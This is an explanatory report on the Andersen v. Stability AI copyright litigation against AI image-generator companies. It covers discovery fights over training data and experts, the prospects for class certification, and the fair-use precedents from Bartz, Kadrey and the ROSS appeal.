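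The quotation was a good choice, because "lavish fantasy scenes" is hardly a complete list of concrete elements. But Orrick treated the request as an attempt to reopen his decision and refused it on 30 September 2024. He wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024) that Midjourney had not identified a decisive legal argument he had missed, and that "it simply dislikes my conclusion". He told the company to get the details by sending the artists written questions, and then to challenge the claim at summary judgment.

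More than a year later, the two sides were still arguing over those details. In December 2025 they asked Cisneros to decide whether the artists had to provide more information about their trade dress, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Andersen, Midjourney ask Magistrate Judge to resolve 2 disputes* (2025). It is unclear how she ruled.

Defining the trade dress precisely is risky for the artists as well as for Midjourney. If Kaye's definition includes three panels, thin ink lines and scenes from her own life, a single Midjourney drawing of a chef would match only part of it. If she drops the panels and the autobiography, what remains is loose black-and-white line drawing, which many other cartoonists use. Not choosing a definition is also risky, because Midjourney has already cited a 2007 case in which another judge in the same district granted summary judgment against parts of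 a claimed trade dress because they were too broad.

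## The evidence exchanged and disputed before trial

When the artists sued, the best evidence for their copyright claims was in the companies' files: the training data, the code that processed it and the messages employees wrote while building the models. Discovery has given the artists access to much of this material. It has also led to many disputes, and Magistrate Judge Cisneros's rulings on them limit the material the artists' experts can use.

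### What the artists have to find

For a claim over one registered painting, Gregory Manchess may need evidence that a company downloaded the painting, used it to train a particular model and left a protected part of it in the finished model.

The best proof that a company downloaded a picture is a copy in its stored data. An entry in LAION-5B is weaker evidence, because the picture may have disappeared from the web before the company tried to fetch it. Proving that the company trained a model on the picture requires records that connect stored files with training runs, since a company may store pictures that it later filters out. Neither the stored data nor these records can establish what the model retained, so an expert has to test whether the model reproduces the picture.

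### What each side had handed over by January 2026

In a large case, companies search only some employees' files. The two sides agree on search terms and on a list of "custodians", the people whose emails, messages and documents a company will search. The custodian numbers below come from the *Joint Status Report* (Saveri, Lovejoy, Kamdar and colleagues, 2025), which the parties filed in October 2025. The other figures come from the *Joint Case Management Statement* of January 2026.

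| Party | Custodians agreed by October 2025 | Documents | Pages | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 6 | 22,984 | 167,486 | more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B |
| Midjourney | 6 | 4,944 | 79,257 | hard drives and access through Google's cloud, size not given |
| Stability AI | 7 | 4,512 | 20,282 | about 100 terabytes |
| DeviantArt | 4 | 1,530 | 6,145 | says it has no relevant LAION data |
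| The eight artists | not applicable | more than 24,600 | 180,368 | not applicable |

The artists had handed over more documents than any of the companies, and Runway had handed over more than twice as many as the other three companies combined. These totals are a poor guide to the value of the evidence, because one spreadsheet matching datasets to models could be worth more to the artists than thousands of emails. Midjourney and Runway had also made the source code for the models at issue available for inspection.

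Stability AI did not agree on search terms for its custodians until 8 October 2025, five days after the other three companies were due to finish most of their document production.

The artists can also question witnesses under oath in depositions. They asked for 60, and Cisneros allowed 30, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros order re ESI and deposition protocol* (2025). The limit does not cover experts, outsiders or former employees. Emad Mostaque left Stability AI in 2024, so deposing him about his remark that the model could "recreate" its training images probably would not count towards the 30.

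### Searching 100 terabytes without an index

Stability AI's training data consists of more than 260,000 stored objects, averaging about 385 megabytes each. That is far too big for an ordinary web picture, so most of the objects are presumably bundles of pictures. Their total size matches the 100,000 gigabytes that a Stability AI speaker once gave for a training set of 2 billion images. If the speaker was describing the same data, the average object holds about 7,700 pictures.

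An expert could search a collection of that size by computer. At 1,000 pictures a second, comparing 2 billion would take about 23 days, and the search could cover resized versions as well as identical files. But finding Manchess's painting would prove only that Stability AI had stored it. The artists also need to know whether that bundle was used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0, XL 1.0, another model or none at all. Without a guide, an expert would have to infer the answer from file names, dates and code, and the companies' experts could dispute it.

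Stability AI argued that it had produced the data the way it keeps it, which federal rules generally allow for documents. It added that the artists had never asked for a "roadmap" or for documents explaining how files relate to models, so they would have to make a new request. The artists said their existing requests covered both.

The rule supports Stability AI's first point, but that does little to justify withholding the guide. If the company's engineers use a document to navigate the data, that document is also evidence, and probably more useful than most of the 100 terabytes. By January the two sides had agreed on the format of the data but were still discussing how Stability AI would explain the way it was organised. It is unclear what the artists eventually received.

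Runway handed over what it identified as the LAION-5B data in its possession. At the 50 kilobytes per picture implied by the Stability AI speaker's figures, 60 terabytes would hold about 1.2 billion pictures, or about a fifth of the index. This is a rough estimate because file sizes vary. If a painting is missing from Runway's drives, the company may still have had it once, because Runway can hand over only what it still holds.

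### Midjourney's other datasets

Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that, two days after Disney sued Midjourney in June 2025, the artists asked Cisneros to make the company hand over every dataset it had trained on. Midjourney wanted to hand over only the data from LAION, saying the rest was irrelevant and too burdensome to produce.

The artists argued that reproducing a registered picture counts as copying wherever the picture came from. They had not pleaded that case, though the argument may be right under copyright law. In the 27 June order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Cisneros pointed out that both of their copyright claims against Midjourney concerned works in the LAION datasets. The artists blamed inconsistent drafting, which did not persuade her. She wrote that they could not use discovery to look for evidence of claims they had not made.

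The artists also argued that they needed the full data to rebut a fair use defence. They expected Midjourney to say that any copying was fair because their pictures made up such a tiny share of its training data. Cisneros thought they had misread the law, because the relevant factor compares the amount taken with the whole of the artist's work, so a picture's share of the dataset does not matter. They could use a written question to find out how big the other datasets were. She left them free to try again if they could explain how the content of those datasets would help them answer a fair use defence.

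In late February 2026, the court allowed the artists to file their third amended complaint. The law firm McKool Smith, which tracks AI copyright cases, read the partly redacted allegations as drawing on evidence about training data connected with DeviantArt's DreamUp and about Midjourney's use of DataComp xLarge, a dataset separate from LAION's. If that reading is correct, Cisneros's main reason for refusing the request no longer applies to DataComp, and the artists learned about the dataset from other evidence after failing to get the data itself. It is not publicly known whether Midjourney has since had to produce the data.

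### How Midjourney filtered its pictures

Midjourney told the artists that it had filtered LAION-400M and LAION-5B "to prepare a dataset of desirable images for use in training". In a joint letter of 17 December 2025, the artists asked Cisneros to make Midjourney name each filter, say where it came from and what it did, list the datasets and model versions it was used on, and give the threshold for keeping or rejecting an image.

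The plaintiffs said the answers would show that Midjourney had deliberately chosen high-quality copyrighted pictures. They were most concerned about a filter for watermarks. They said Midjourney had built a way to recognise pictures that were probably under copyright and then trained on them anyway. This could help prove that the copying was wilful, which can increase damages.

Midjourney called that account "exactly wrong". The lawyers blacked out its explanation of the watermark filter in the public copy of the letter, along with much of the evidence the artists quoted, so an outsider cannot tell which side described the filter correctly. Midjourney mainly objected that the artists had asked how it trained its models, in a question that did not contain the word "filter". It said they could send another question if they wanted details about filters, subject to the limit on how many each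 side may ask.

McKool Smith reported in mid-February 2026 that the court had refused the artists' request to make Midjourney give more detailed answers about its training process. The ruling may do them little practical harm, because they already had internal documents that listed filters by name and version. Fact discovery was also then due to run until 1 June, which left them time to send the question Midjourney had invited.

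The filters are relevant to wilfulness, but more basically, they helped determine which works Midjourney trained on. If Manchess's painting is in the LAION data but a filter rejected it, Midjourney did not train on it in that round, though it would still have copied the file when downloading it. The artists also argue that each round of filtering made another copy. Details of the filtering could therefore hurt the artists' case on some works and help it on others.

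Later in 2026, Cisneros ordered Midjourney to answer further questions in a discovery dispute, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The court redacted all of the questions, so it is unclear whether they concerned filters, other datasets or something else.

### Why Ben Zhao cannot see the confidential evidence

The artists first chose Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago, to examine the data and code. He leads the Glaze Project, which makes tools to protect artists from image generators. One tool, Glaze, subtly changes a digital picture so that AI models cannot accurately imitate the artist's style. Another, Nightshade, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them makes mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when a user asks for a cow.

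The companies objected to showing Zhao their source code, training data and other highly confidential material. Under the case's confidentiality rules, they had to prove that the risk of harm outweighed the artists' need for him to see it.

The companies said that Zhao could use what he learned to damage their models more effectively. The artists answered that Zhao was an academic who relied on research grants and did not compete for anyone's customers. They also said that the material would not help his research, because he could not learn from it whether the companies had detected and removed pictures altered with Nightshade. They argued that his tools harm only models trained on art that the companies had misappropriated.

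Cisneros sided with the companies in *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 14 July 2025). She treated Zhao as a competitor because his tools make the companies' models less reliable. She wrote that the argument about misappropriation was premature because whether the companies misappropriated anything is the central issue in the case. She accepted that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished and did not suggest that Zhao would misuse anything on purpose. But he had not agreed to stop developing similar tools during the lawsuit, and she doubted that anyone could keep knowledge of the disclosed material entirely out of later work.

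In weighing the need for Zhao, Cisneros concluded that he was well qualified but not uniquely so. Her main example of an alternative was Emily Wenger, his former student, who was already an expert in the Google case. Cisneros had asked both sides in June whether Wenger could replace him, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros asks parties in Andersen v. Stability* (2025).

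Wenger's own work on Glaze makes her a less convincing example, because the companies might have objected to her for much the same reason. Cisneros took no position on whether she would be acceptable. But the judge in the Google case had let Wenger serve over the defendants' objections, and the artists could have relied on that decision if they had proposed her.

The artists asked Orrick to overturn the decision. The companies' best evidence was in their reply, Stability AI's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025). During the dispute, Zhao had co-written a paper about a new tool called Hemlock, in which the researchers complained that they could not obtain "any concrete information about training data" for SDXL, a Stability AI model whose training data the artists wanted him to inspect. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the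 claim that the data would be useless to him.

Orrick upheld the ruling on 29 August. In his *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he acknowledged that no earlier case had dealt with quite this problem and that Cisneros had expanded the idea of a competitor to cover an academic, but he found no clear error in that. He also invited the artists to propose a new schedule if they had good cause to need time for another expert.

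Zhao may still testify, as long as he does not see the highly confidential material. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so he could test whether it reproduces the artists' registered works without seeing company files. He cannot search the confidential training data for a painting, or trace the painting through the code into a particular model. The ruling therefore hurts the artists most in proving that their works were downloaded and used. It also hurts them more against Midjourney, whose models are not available to download.

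### Whose files DeviantArt has to search

DeviantArt had chosen four senior executives as its custodians. In December 2025 the artists asked it to add four more, including Nikolay Surovenko, a machine-learning engineer. They complained that DeviantArt had produced only 428 documents and suggested that executives might know little about daily work on DreamUp.

The dispute began at the start of discovery, when the artists wanted 25 custodians at each company and the companies wanted five. Cisneros settled on up to twelve. In *Andersen, et al v. Stability AI Ltd* (Saveri and Lovejoy, 2025), a joint letter to her, the artists said this entitled them to twelve without justifying each name. DeviantArt said they had to show each person was likely to have relevant documents that the company had not already searched. It argued that three of the four disputed custodians had not worked on the relevant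 parts of DreamUp and that the fourth reported to people already on the list. It offered two of the four as a compromise. The artists replied that files could not be both irrelevant to DreamUp and duplicates of files about it.

Cisneros took a position between the two, ruling that DeviantArt could object to a name but had to prove that the request was abusive or unduly burdensome, which it had not done. eDiscovery Today's *Request for Four Document Custodians Granted by Court* (2026) reports that she ordered DeviantArt on 12 December to add all four. She accepted the artists' explanation that Surovenko's work had shaped DreamUp, and noted that he might have documents his supervisor never received. By 7 January, DeviantArt's total had risen to 1,530 documents.

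Surovenko's files could matter because, as the artists told Cisneros, DeviantArt's own documents connected him with training runs based on LAION data and with the development of a CLIP model. DeviantArt said the documents concerned other projects and that it had played no part in training Stable Diffusion. Both accounts could be true, since DeviantArt could have copied artists' pictures for its own project without helping to train Stable Diffusion. The artists have accused it of direct copying since February 2026. Its statement that it has no relevant LAION data leaves open whether it once had some or took pictures from elsewhere.

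### Evidence about money

In the artists' largest discovery win since then, Cisneros ordered Stability AI to list its enterprise customers by 15 April 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen's discovery request*). Stability AI had objected that the list was highly sensitive commercial information. Cisneros held that it was relevant to fair use, including how commercial the company's use was and how that use affected the market for the artists' work. She also found that the existing confidentiality rules would protect the names and that Stability AI had not shown that answering would be a heavy burden.

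She was more generous with this request than with the one for Midjourney's datasets. She wrote that she was reluctant to cut off the artists' theories early because fair use for generative AI is unsettled. The artists can use the list to look for publishers, game studios or advertisers that used to commission illustrators and now pay for an image generator. A few well-documented examples would be much better evidence of lost work than a general claim that AI competes with artists. The list has no direct bearing on whether Stability AI copied anything.

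The companies have sought evidence about the artists' income. In November 2026, Cisneros ordered the artists to list all their art-related income from 1 January 2020 to the end of 2025 by source, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. They must write out the answer rather than simply point to their records. She refused to make them hand over their tax returns, which would also have exposed income unrelated to art.

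The period runs from more than two and a half years before Stable Diffusion's release to more than three years after it, so the artists' income before and after can be compared. If an artist's commissions rose after 2022, the companies will cite that as evidence that image generators did no harm. If they fell, the artists still have to rule out other causes, such as the end of a book series or a change in how much the artist worked. Eight careers are too few to measure the effect on a whole market. The breakdown by source is more useful than a total because it could separate income from, say, book covers from income from teaching, which an image generator is less likely to replace.

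### What the expert reports must supply

Orrick said in 2024 that the kind of infringement claim the artists have "depends on how Stable Diffusion works and is implemented by users other than Stability", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). Lawyers cannot give evidence on those questions themselves, but federal rules allow expert witnesses to give opinions that will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. The opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.

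The artists' technical expert has to start with particular registered works and trace each one as far as the evidence allows. A useful report would identify the stored file, explain how the expert matched it to the registered picture, and provide the records that connect it to a named model. This may require rebuilding the missing index in Stability AI's case, and it requires accounting for the filters in Midjourney's.

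The expert needs a separate test to determine whether a model kept a work, and the published experiments show how to do it well. The expert should prompt the model with text, not the artist's own picture, and report how many images it produced before one matched. To rule out ordinary resemblance, the report should also compare the match with images the same model makes from captions of pictures it has not memorised.

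It is unclear whom the artists have found to replace Zhao in examining the confidential data. An expert who joined during 2026 has had far less time with the data than Zhao would have had. The artists can win their claim about training without proving that a model kept anything it was trained on, so an expert short of time would do better to concentrate on tracing files.

The companies also need experts, since they have to prove fair use, and they have already seen some of the opposing evidence. Runway asked for material from the Google case, in which Andersen and Zhang are also involved. The court ordered the artists to hand over expert reports, deposition transcripts and other discovery from that case by 18 February 2026, according to McKool Smith. If an expert for the artists now contradicts one of those reports, the companies' lawyers can point it out.

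The economists have the least time because Cisneros's order on the artists' income came only about three weeks before the opening reports were due. They may not be able to analyze the income figures fully until the responses and replies in early 2027.

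## Whether the artists can sue for a class of millions

The eight artists want to represent everyone in the United States whose pictures were used to train the companies' image generators. To do so, they must prove that they meet the conditions in Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. They can easily show that the group is large, but it will be much harder to show that one trial could decide claims over millions of pictures when nobody has a list of the owners.

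### Who would belong to the class

In the November 2023 complaint, Joseph Saveri Law Firm proposed six classes:

| Proposed class | Members |
|---|---|
| Injunctive relief class | Owners of a copyright interest in any work used to train the companies' generators |
| Damages class | The same owners |
| LAION-5B subclass | Owners of a registered copyright in a LAION-5B work used for training |
| LAION-400M subclass | Owners of a registered copyright in a LAION-400M work used for training |
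| DeviantArt subclass | Damages class members who had a DeviantArt account and posted work there that was used for training |
| Midjourney named artists | People on Midjourney's list of names whose names appeared in users' prompts |

The February 2026 complaint added more classes, as MLex reported, so Orrick will rule on different wording.

The 2023 version had several problems the artists needed to fix. Its damages class did not require registration. The two LAION subclasses required it but set no deadline. Every class except the one for Midjourney's named artists covered only people and organisations with US nationality or a permanent home in the country, which seems to exclude Grzegorz Rutkowski, who lives in Poland. Yet those classes could include Getty and Disney, which are already suing on their own.

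### The four basic requirements

**Numerosity** means that the group is too large for every member to join the lawsuit individually. The artists estimated at least thousands of members in 2023 and millions in the *Joint Case Management Statement* of January 2026, and either figure would be enough.

**Commonality** requires at least one important question with the same answer for the whole group. The artists listed six:

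- Did the companies infringe copyright by copying works for training?
- Does fair use or another defence excuse them?
- Should the court order them to stop, and how far should the order go?
- What damages do they owe?
- Did Midjourney misuse artists' trade dress by imitating their styles?
- Did Midjourney mislead people into thinking that artists endorsed it?

The questions about training and fair use are the most promising for a class action, because each company put huge numbers of pictures through much the same process. Trade dress is a poor fit because readers might recognise Julia Kaye's comics by their look but not Rutkowski's paintings, so a jury would have to consider each artist separately.

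**Typicality** means that the eight artists' claims resemble those of the people they want to represent. The artists say the same conduct harmed everyone. The companies could reply that LAION also contains product photographs, logos and holiday snaps, whose owners may not have suffered the losses an illustrator would. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reports that, in a California case about artists' work in advertisements on Meta's platforms, the judge was inclined to refuse certification because of concerns about both commonality and typicality, though that case did not concern AI training.

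**Adequacy** requires that the representatives and their lawyers protect the whole group. Some artists use image generators and may not want a court to restrict them. Anthropic raised a similar objection in *Bartz*, the class action over pirated books. Judge William Alsup answered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that authors happy to give their books away could leave the class and do so. That answer works for a damages class, but members of an injunctive class normally have no right to leave.

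Representatives must also have suitable claims of their own. Alsup removed Andrea Bartz and another author as representatives because they had transferred their rights to companies they controlled, but he let the companies replace them. In *Andersen*, Rutkowski and Karla Ortiz would be weak representatives for a class of registered owners suing all four companies. Rutkowski was not among the artists with registered works, and Ortiz's copyright claim was only against Runway.

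### Weighing common questions against individual ones

A class seeking damages must also show that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is superior to other ways of resolving the dispute.

The companies told Orrick that "numerous individual issues will predominate", but did not list them. Under Ninth Circuit law, the judge identifies the questions central to each claim, separates the common ones from the individual ones, and decides which matter more. Some individual questions can remain if a jury could manage them.

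The claim about training copies has the best chance of passing this test, because much of the evidence about how a company downloaded and processed pictures would apply to every member of the class. The model theory is much less likely to pass, because proof that Stable Diffusion memorised one member's picture does little to show that it memorised another's. The artists would therefore do better to build a class of millions around the training claim.

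The argument for superiority is strongest for people with only a few pictures at stake, since a lawsuit against an AI company would cost far more than most of them could afford. It is weaker for owners of large collections, such as EVOX, which is suing three of the *Andersen* defendants by itself over its car photographs.

### Tracing the owner of one drawing

An example in the 2023 complaint shows how hard the individual questions could be. Ortiz found her pencil drawing *Serf and Greyhounds* by searching LAION's index. The caption matched the one on her website and gave the drawing's title, size, medium, gallery and 2012 exhibition, but not her name. The web address led to a server run by Squarespace, a website host, and did not contain her name either.

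Ortiz could recognise her own drawing, but lawyers for a class would often have to start with a web address and a caption and look for the owner. The address might no longer work, or it might lead to a fan who had reposted the picture. Even if the lawyers found the artist, a publisher, game company or film studio might own the copyright.

The lawyers would then have to look for a registration. People can search the Copyright Office's online catalogue by title or name, but not by picture. One registration may also cover a whole collection, as Sarah Andersen's do, without naming each comic. Owners of foreign works don't have to register before suing, as *Case Update Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) explains, so the lawyers might also need to establish whether a picture counts as American.

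A copyright owner can generally claim statutory damages only if the work was registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Ortiz registered some works after the lawsuit started, when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already public. If those works were copied to train that model, she would probably have to prove her actual losses or Runway's profits from the infringement. A class with many members in her position could require a lot of individual evidence.

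Class members may also differ in what uses of their work they have permitted. Artists who post pictures on a platform usually accept terms that let the platform use them. This is less of a problem in *Andersen* than in the Google case, because DeviantArt is the only defendant whose main business is hosting artists' work, and permission for DeviantArt to display a painting does not automatically let Stability AI train on it. But some owners have released pictures under licences that allow anyone to reuse them, and the companies could argue that those licences covered training.

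Finally, the lawyers would have to show that a company trained on the picture, which a LAION entry alone does not prove. Doing all this by hand is unrealistic, because checking even one in a thousand of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, at five minutes each, would take about 490,000 hours.

A better method would be to ask owners to submit their pictures and registration certificates, then search the companies' training data for the pictures by computer. The Ninth Circuit does not make plaintiffs prove at the outset that they can identify every class member, which helps the artists. The companies could still challenge ownership, permission and registration, so whether the method was practical would depend on how many claims they disputed.

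DeviantArt's members should be easier to contact, since the site presumably has their email addresses. Some LAION captions even include usernames, such as Rutkowski's "88grzes". But an account holder may have posted someone else's picture, and many members may have no copyright registrations. The complaint listed none for Kelly McKernan or Hawke Southworth, who both had DeviantArt accounts.

### Why the book authors' class was easier to certify

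Anthropic had downloaded about seven million book files from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. On 17 July 2025, Alsup certified a class of owners of books from those libraries. He refused to certify one for Books3, a third pirated collection of 196,640 files, largely because its books came with different records.

| | LibGen and PiLiMi | Books3 | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What describes each item | Catalogue with title, author, publisher and ISBN | File name | Web address, caption and dimensions |
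| How to find a registration | Usually through the ISBN | Title and author, if the file name includes them | No standard identifier |
| Class certified | Yes | No | Not yet decided |

The authors' lawyers could use the ISBN, a number that identifies a particular edition of a book, to find the copyright registration and the presumed owner. The catalogues also included a hash for each file, a short code calculated from its contents, which let a computer check whether Anthropic had downloaded the file listed. For LibGen, figures from Anthropic's own expert suggested an error rate below 1%.

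By contrast, one Books3 file was named just "math". LAION's captions are often more informative, but they are much closer to Books3's file names than to a library catalogue.

Alsup also kept difficult claims out of the class. He included only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent that had been registered early enough for their owners to claim statutory damages. He required the lawyers to file a complete list of works by 1 September. The eventual settlement class covered only books on such a list, according to the *Order on Final Approval* (2026).

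*Bartz* gives the artists some useful arguments. Alsup accepted that individual questions about ownership need not defeat a class whose claims all come from the same mass copying. He rejected the idea that "as the scope of copying grows, so does the impunity". He also approved of a matching method, designed by Ben Zhao, that compares hashes of a book's sentences. Three days earlier, Magistrate Judge Cisneros had barred Zhao from the confidential evidence in *Andersen*. An expert would need a different method for pictures, since cropping or resizing changes the file.

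But Alsup certified a class over pirated downloads, not over AI training, which he had already found to be fair use in that case. He also expected few ownership disputes because authors and publishers do business together and could settle their differences. An illustrator has no business relationship with a stranger who reposts her work.

A narrower class would therefore have a better chance of being certified than the ones proposed in 2023. It could cover owners who registered their works before a company trained on them and whose works an expert can find in that company's data. It might still be large, but it would probably be far smaller than the millions the artists have in mind.

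### The decision pending in the Google case

The litigation over Google's AI training is the closest test of whether visual artists can sue as a class. The firm representing the *Andersen* artists also brought the visual artists' suit that is now part of the Google litigation, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*.

In April 2025, the judge struck out those plaintiffs' "fail-safe" class definition (Berg, 2025, *Google Gets 'Fail-Safe' AI Copyright Class Axed, For Now*). A fail-safe class includes only people who would win, so if the defendant wins, the class has no members for the judgment to bind. The 2023 *Andersen* definitions appear to avoid this problem, because people could belong to the class even if the training was lawful.

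The Google plaintiffs changed their class definition again, and Judge Lee told them to state exactly which classes they wanted before the February 2026 hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*. At the hearing, Google argued that it had acquired the books and images legitimately. The plaintiffs said everything depended on one claim about systematic copying, according to Miller's *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (2026).

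PayAuthors reported that Lee had still not ruled in October, when Google repeated its argument that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved work by work. Her decision will not bind Orrick, but her reasons could matter a great deal. If she refuses to certify the class because of licences that people gave Google, the *Andersen* artists can point out that most of their defendants have no such licences. They would find it much harder to answer a refusal on the ground that nobody can reliably identify who owns the pictures.

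### What happens after the decision

If Orrick refuses to certify any class, everyone except the eight artists will have to sue separately. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, but under the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *American Pipe v. Utah*, that period stops running for members of a proposed class while the judge considers certification. They can then sue individually in the time they have left, but they cannot use the pause to start another class action. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt already say EVOX's claims are too late, according to PayAuthors.

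Orrick could also grant only part of the class certification the artists want. He could certify an injunctive class, which does not have to pass the predominance test but would mainly offer its members a change in the companies' conduct rather than damages. Or he could certify a class for a particular issue, such as fair use, and leave ownership and damages for later.

If the judge in *Andersen* certifies a damages class, its members must receive notice and a chance to opt out. In *Bartz*, Alsup required letters and emails to the authors, publishers and owners named in the registrations, and a notice in a trade journal. The *Andersen* artists could do the same for registered owners, but would probably need online notices to reach others. The result binds anyone who stays in the class.

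The order of Orrick's decisions therefore matters, even though he will hear both motions on the same day. If he finds fair use before certifying a class, the ruling will bind only the eight artists. If he certifies a class first and its members have had a chance to opt out, a later win for the companies could end the claims of everyone who stayed in.

Certification would also pressure the companies to settle, because statutory damages apply to each infringed work. After the *Bartz* ruling, the lawyer Avery Williams told The Recorder that the potential damages could soon motivate Anthropic to settle, and it did the following month. The pressure in *Andersen* would depend mainly on how many works in the class had been registered in time.

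The losing side would have 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for an immediate appeal under Rule 23(f). The Ninth Circuit can refuse to hear the appeal, and the case continues in the meantime unless the trial court or the appeals court pauses it. The Ninth Circuit gives noticeably more deference to a decision certifying a class than to one denying certification, so the companies would find it harder to overturn a loss than the artists would.

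## Whether training image generators on art is fair use

If the artists prove that the companies copied their pictures for training, the companies will argue that the copying was fair use. American judges have disagreed about that defence in three AI cases, none of which concerned pictures. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco each found it fair to train language models on books. In September 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the defence for a legal search engine trained on a competitor's summaries.

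The companies' case is strongest on the purpose of training, because a program that adjusts its weights is doing something very different from a person looking at a painting. Publishers and game studios can use the finished generator instead of hiring an illustrator, so the artists' best argument is harm to their market. The rulings so far suggest that the artists could win on market harm, but only with much better evidence of lost sales than the book authors had.

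The Copyright Act lists four factors for judging fair use:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh the factors together rather than simply counting them, and the first and fourth usually matter most. At a June 2026 appeal hearing on AI training, the judges spent much of their time asking whether the company had put the copied material to a new use and whether its product was a substitute for the original (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*).

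### What "transformative" means

Much of the argument about the first factor is over whether a use is "transformative", meaning it gives the copied material a further purpose or a different character. The Supreme Court has decided two important cases on this since 2021, and each side in *Andersen* favors a different one.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, Oracle's programming platform, to build the Android phone system. The lines named and organised commands that millions of programmers already knew. The Court found the copying fair, largely because Google took what programmers needed to use their skills on a new kind of device. AI companies like this decision because Google won even though it copied the lines exactly and for profit.

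*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a portrait of the musician Prince by the photographer Lynn Goldsmith. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could use the portrait as a reference for one illustration. Warhol made a series of pictures from it. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed another picture from the series to the magazine's parent company for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

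The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court held that this was not enough. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him, and the foundation had charged for its version, so the first factor favoured Goldsmith. The justices ruled only on that factor and only on the 2016 licence.

Orrick has to follow both decisions, and the outcome may depend on how he describes the purpose of a training copy. The companies look like Google if he focuses on the immediate purpose, adjusting a model's weights, but more like the Warhol Foundation if he focuses on the eventual purpose, producing a generator that supplies pictures for book covers, games and advertisements. However, Warhol's portrait plainly used Goldsmith's photograph, while most generated images contain no recognisable part of any one artist's picture.

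Outside groups have already argued over this question in the Philadelphia appeal. Law professors tried to distinguish *Google* in the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) and argued that a copier needs a justification for using the particular work. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which represents creators' interests, argued that *Warhol* weighs heavily against a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original. Technology companies supported the other side in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

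The professors' point is awkward for Midjourney. The company can easily justify copying some pictures, because a model has to learn from something. It has a harder time explaining why it needed Gerald Brom's paintings if public-domain paintings and pictures it could have licensed would have been enough.

### Bartz, Kadrey and the flood of competing works

Judge Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025, and Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. In both cases, authors had sued over books the companies took from pirate libraries.

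Both judges thought that training was highly transformative, because people read books while the companies used them to build a tool that produces text. Both counted the creative nature of books in the authors' favour, and both accepted that the companies reasonably needed to copy whole books. *Fair Use and AI Training*, by Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, points out that neither group of authors had evidence of a model producing text that infringed their books.

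Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether new works that compete with the originals without copying them cause harm under copyright law. Alsup said they do not, and compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competing works. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a language model can produce millions of works in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs. He expected copyright owners to win many cases by arguing this kind of "market dilution".

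Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs barely made the argument and offered no evidence about sales of their own books. Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments".

Alsup's analogy is weak on scale, as Chhabria said. But Chhabria's theory also has a problem, because copyright normally encourages people to make competing works and lets anyone write a detective novel or paint a dragon. If lawful new pictures count as harm, judges need a way to separate the harm caused by copying an artist's work from the harm caused by a cheaper way of making pictures. Chhabria's remarks on dilution also carry less weight than the rest of his ruling because they did not decide the case.

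| Ruling | What the defendant built | Was it transformative? | Market harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Language model | Yes, highly | Rejected dilution and lost training licences | Training fair, but keeping a pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Language model | Yes, highly | Accepted dilution in principle but found no evidence; rejected lost training licences | Fair, on the evidence before the judge |
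| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | Legal search engine | Barely, if at all | Direct competitor, and a developing market for training data | Not fair |

### The Third Circuit's decision in ROSS

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors trained it with about 25,000 memos. They drew on thousands of headnotes for the questions in those memos. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

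On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's headnotes to train its AI was not fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. It had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

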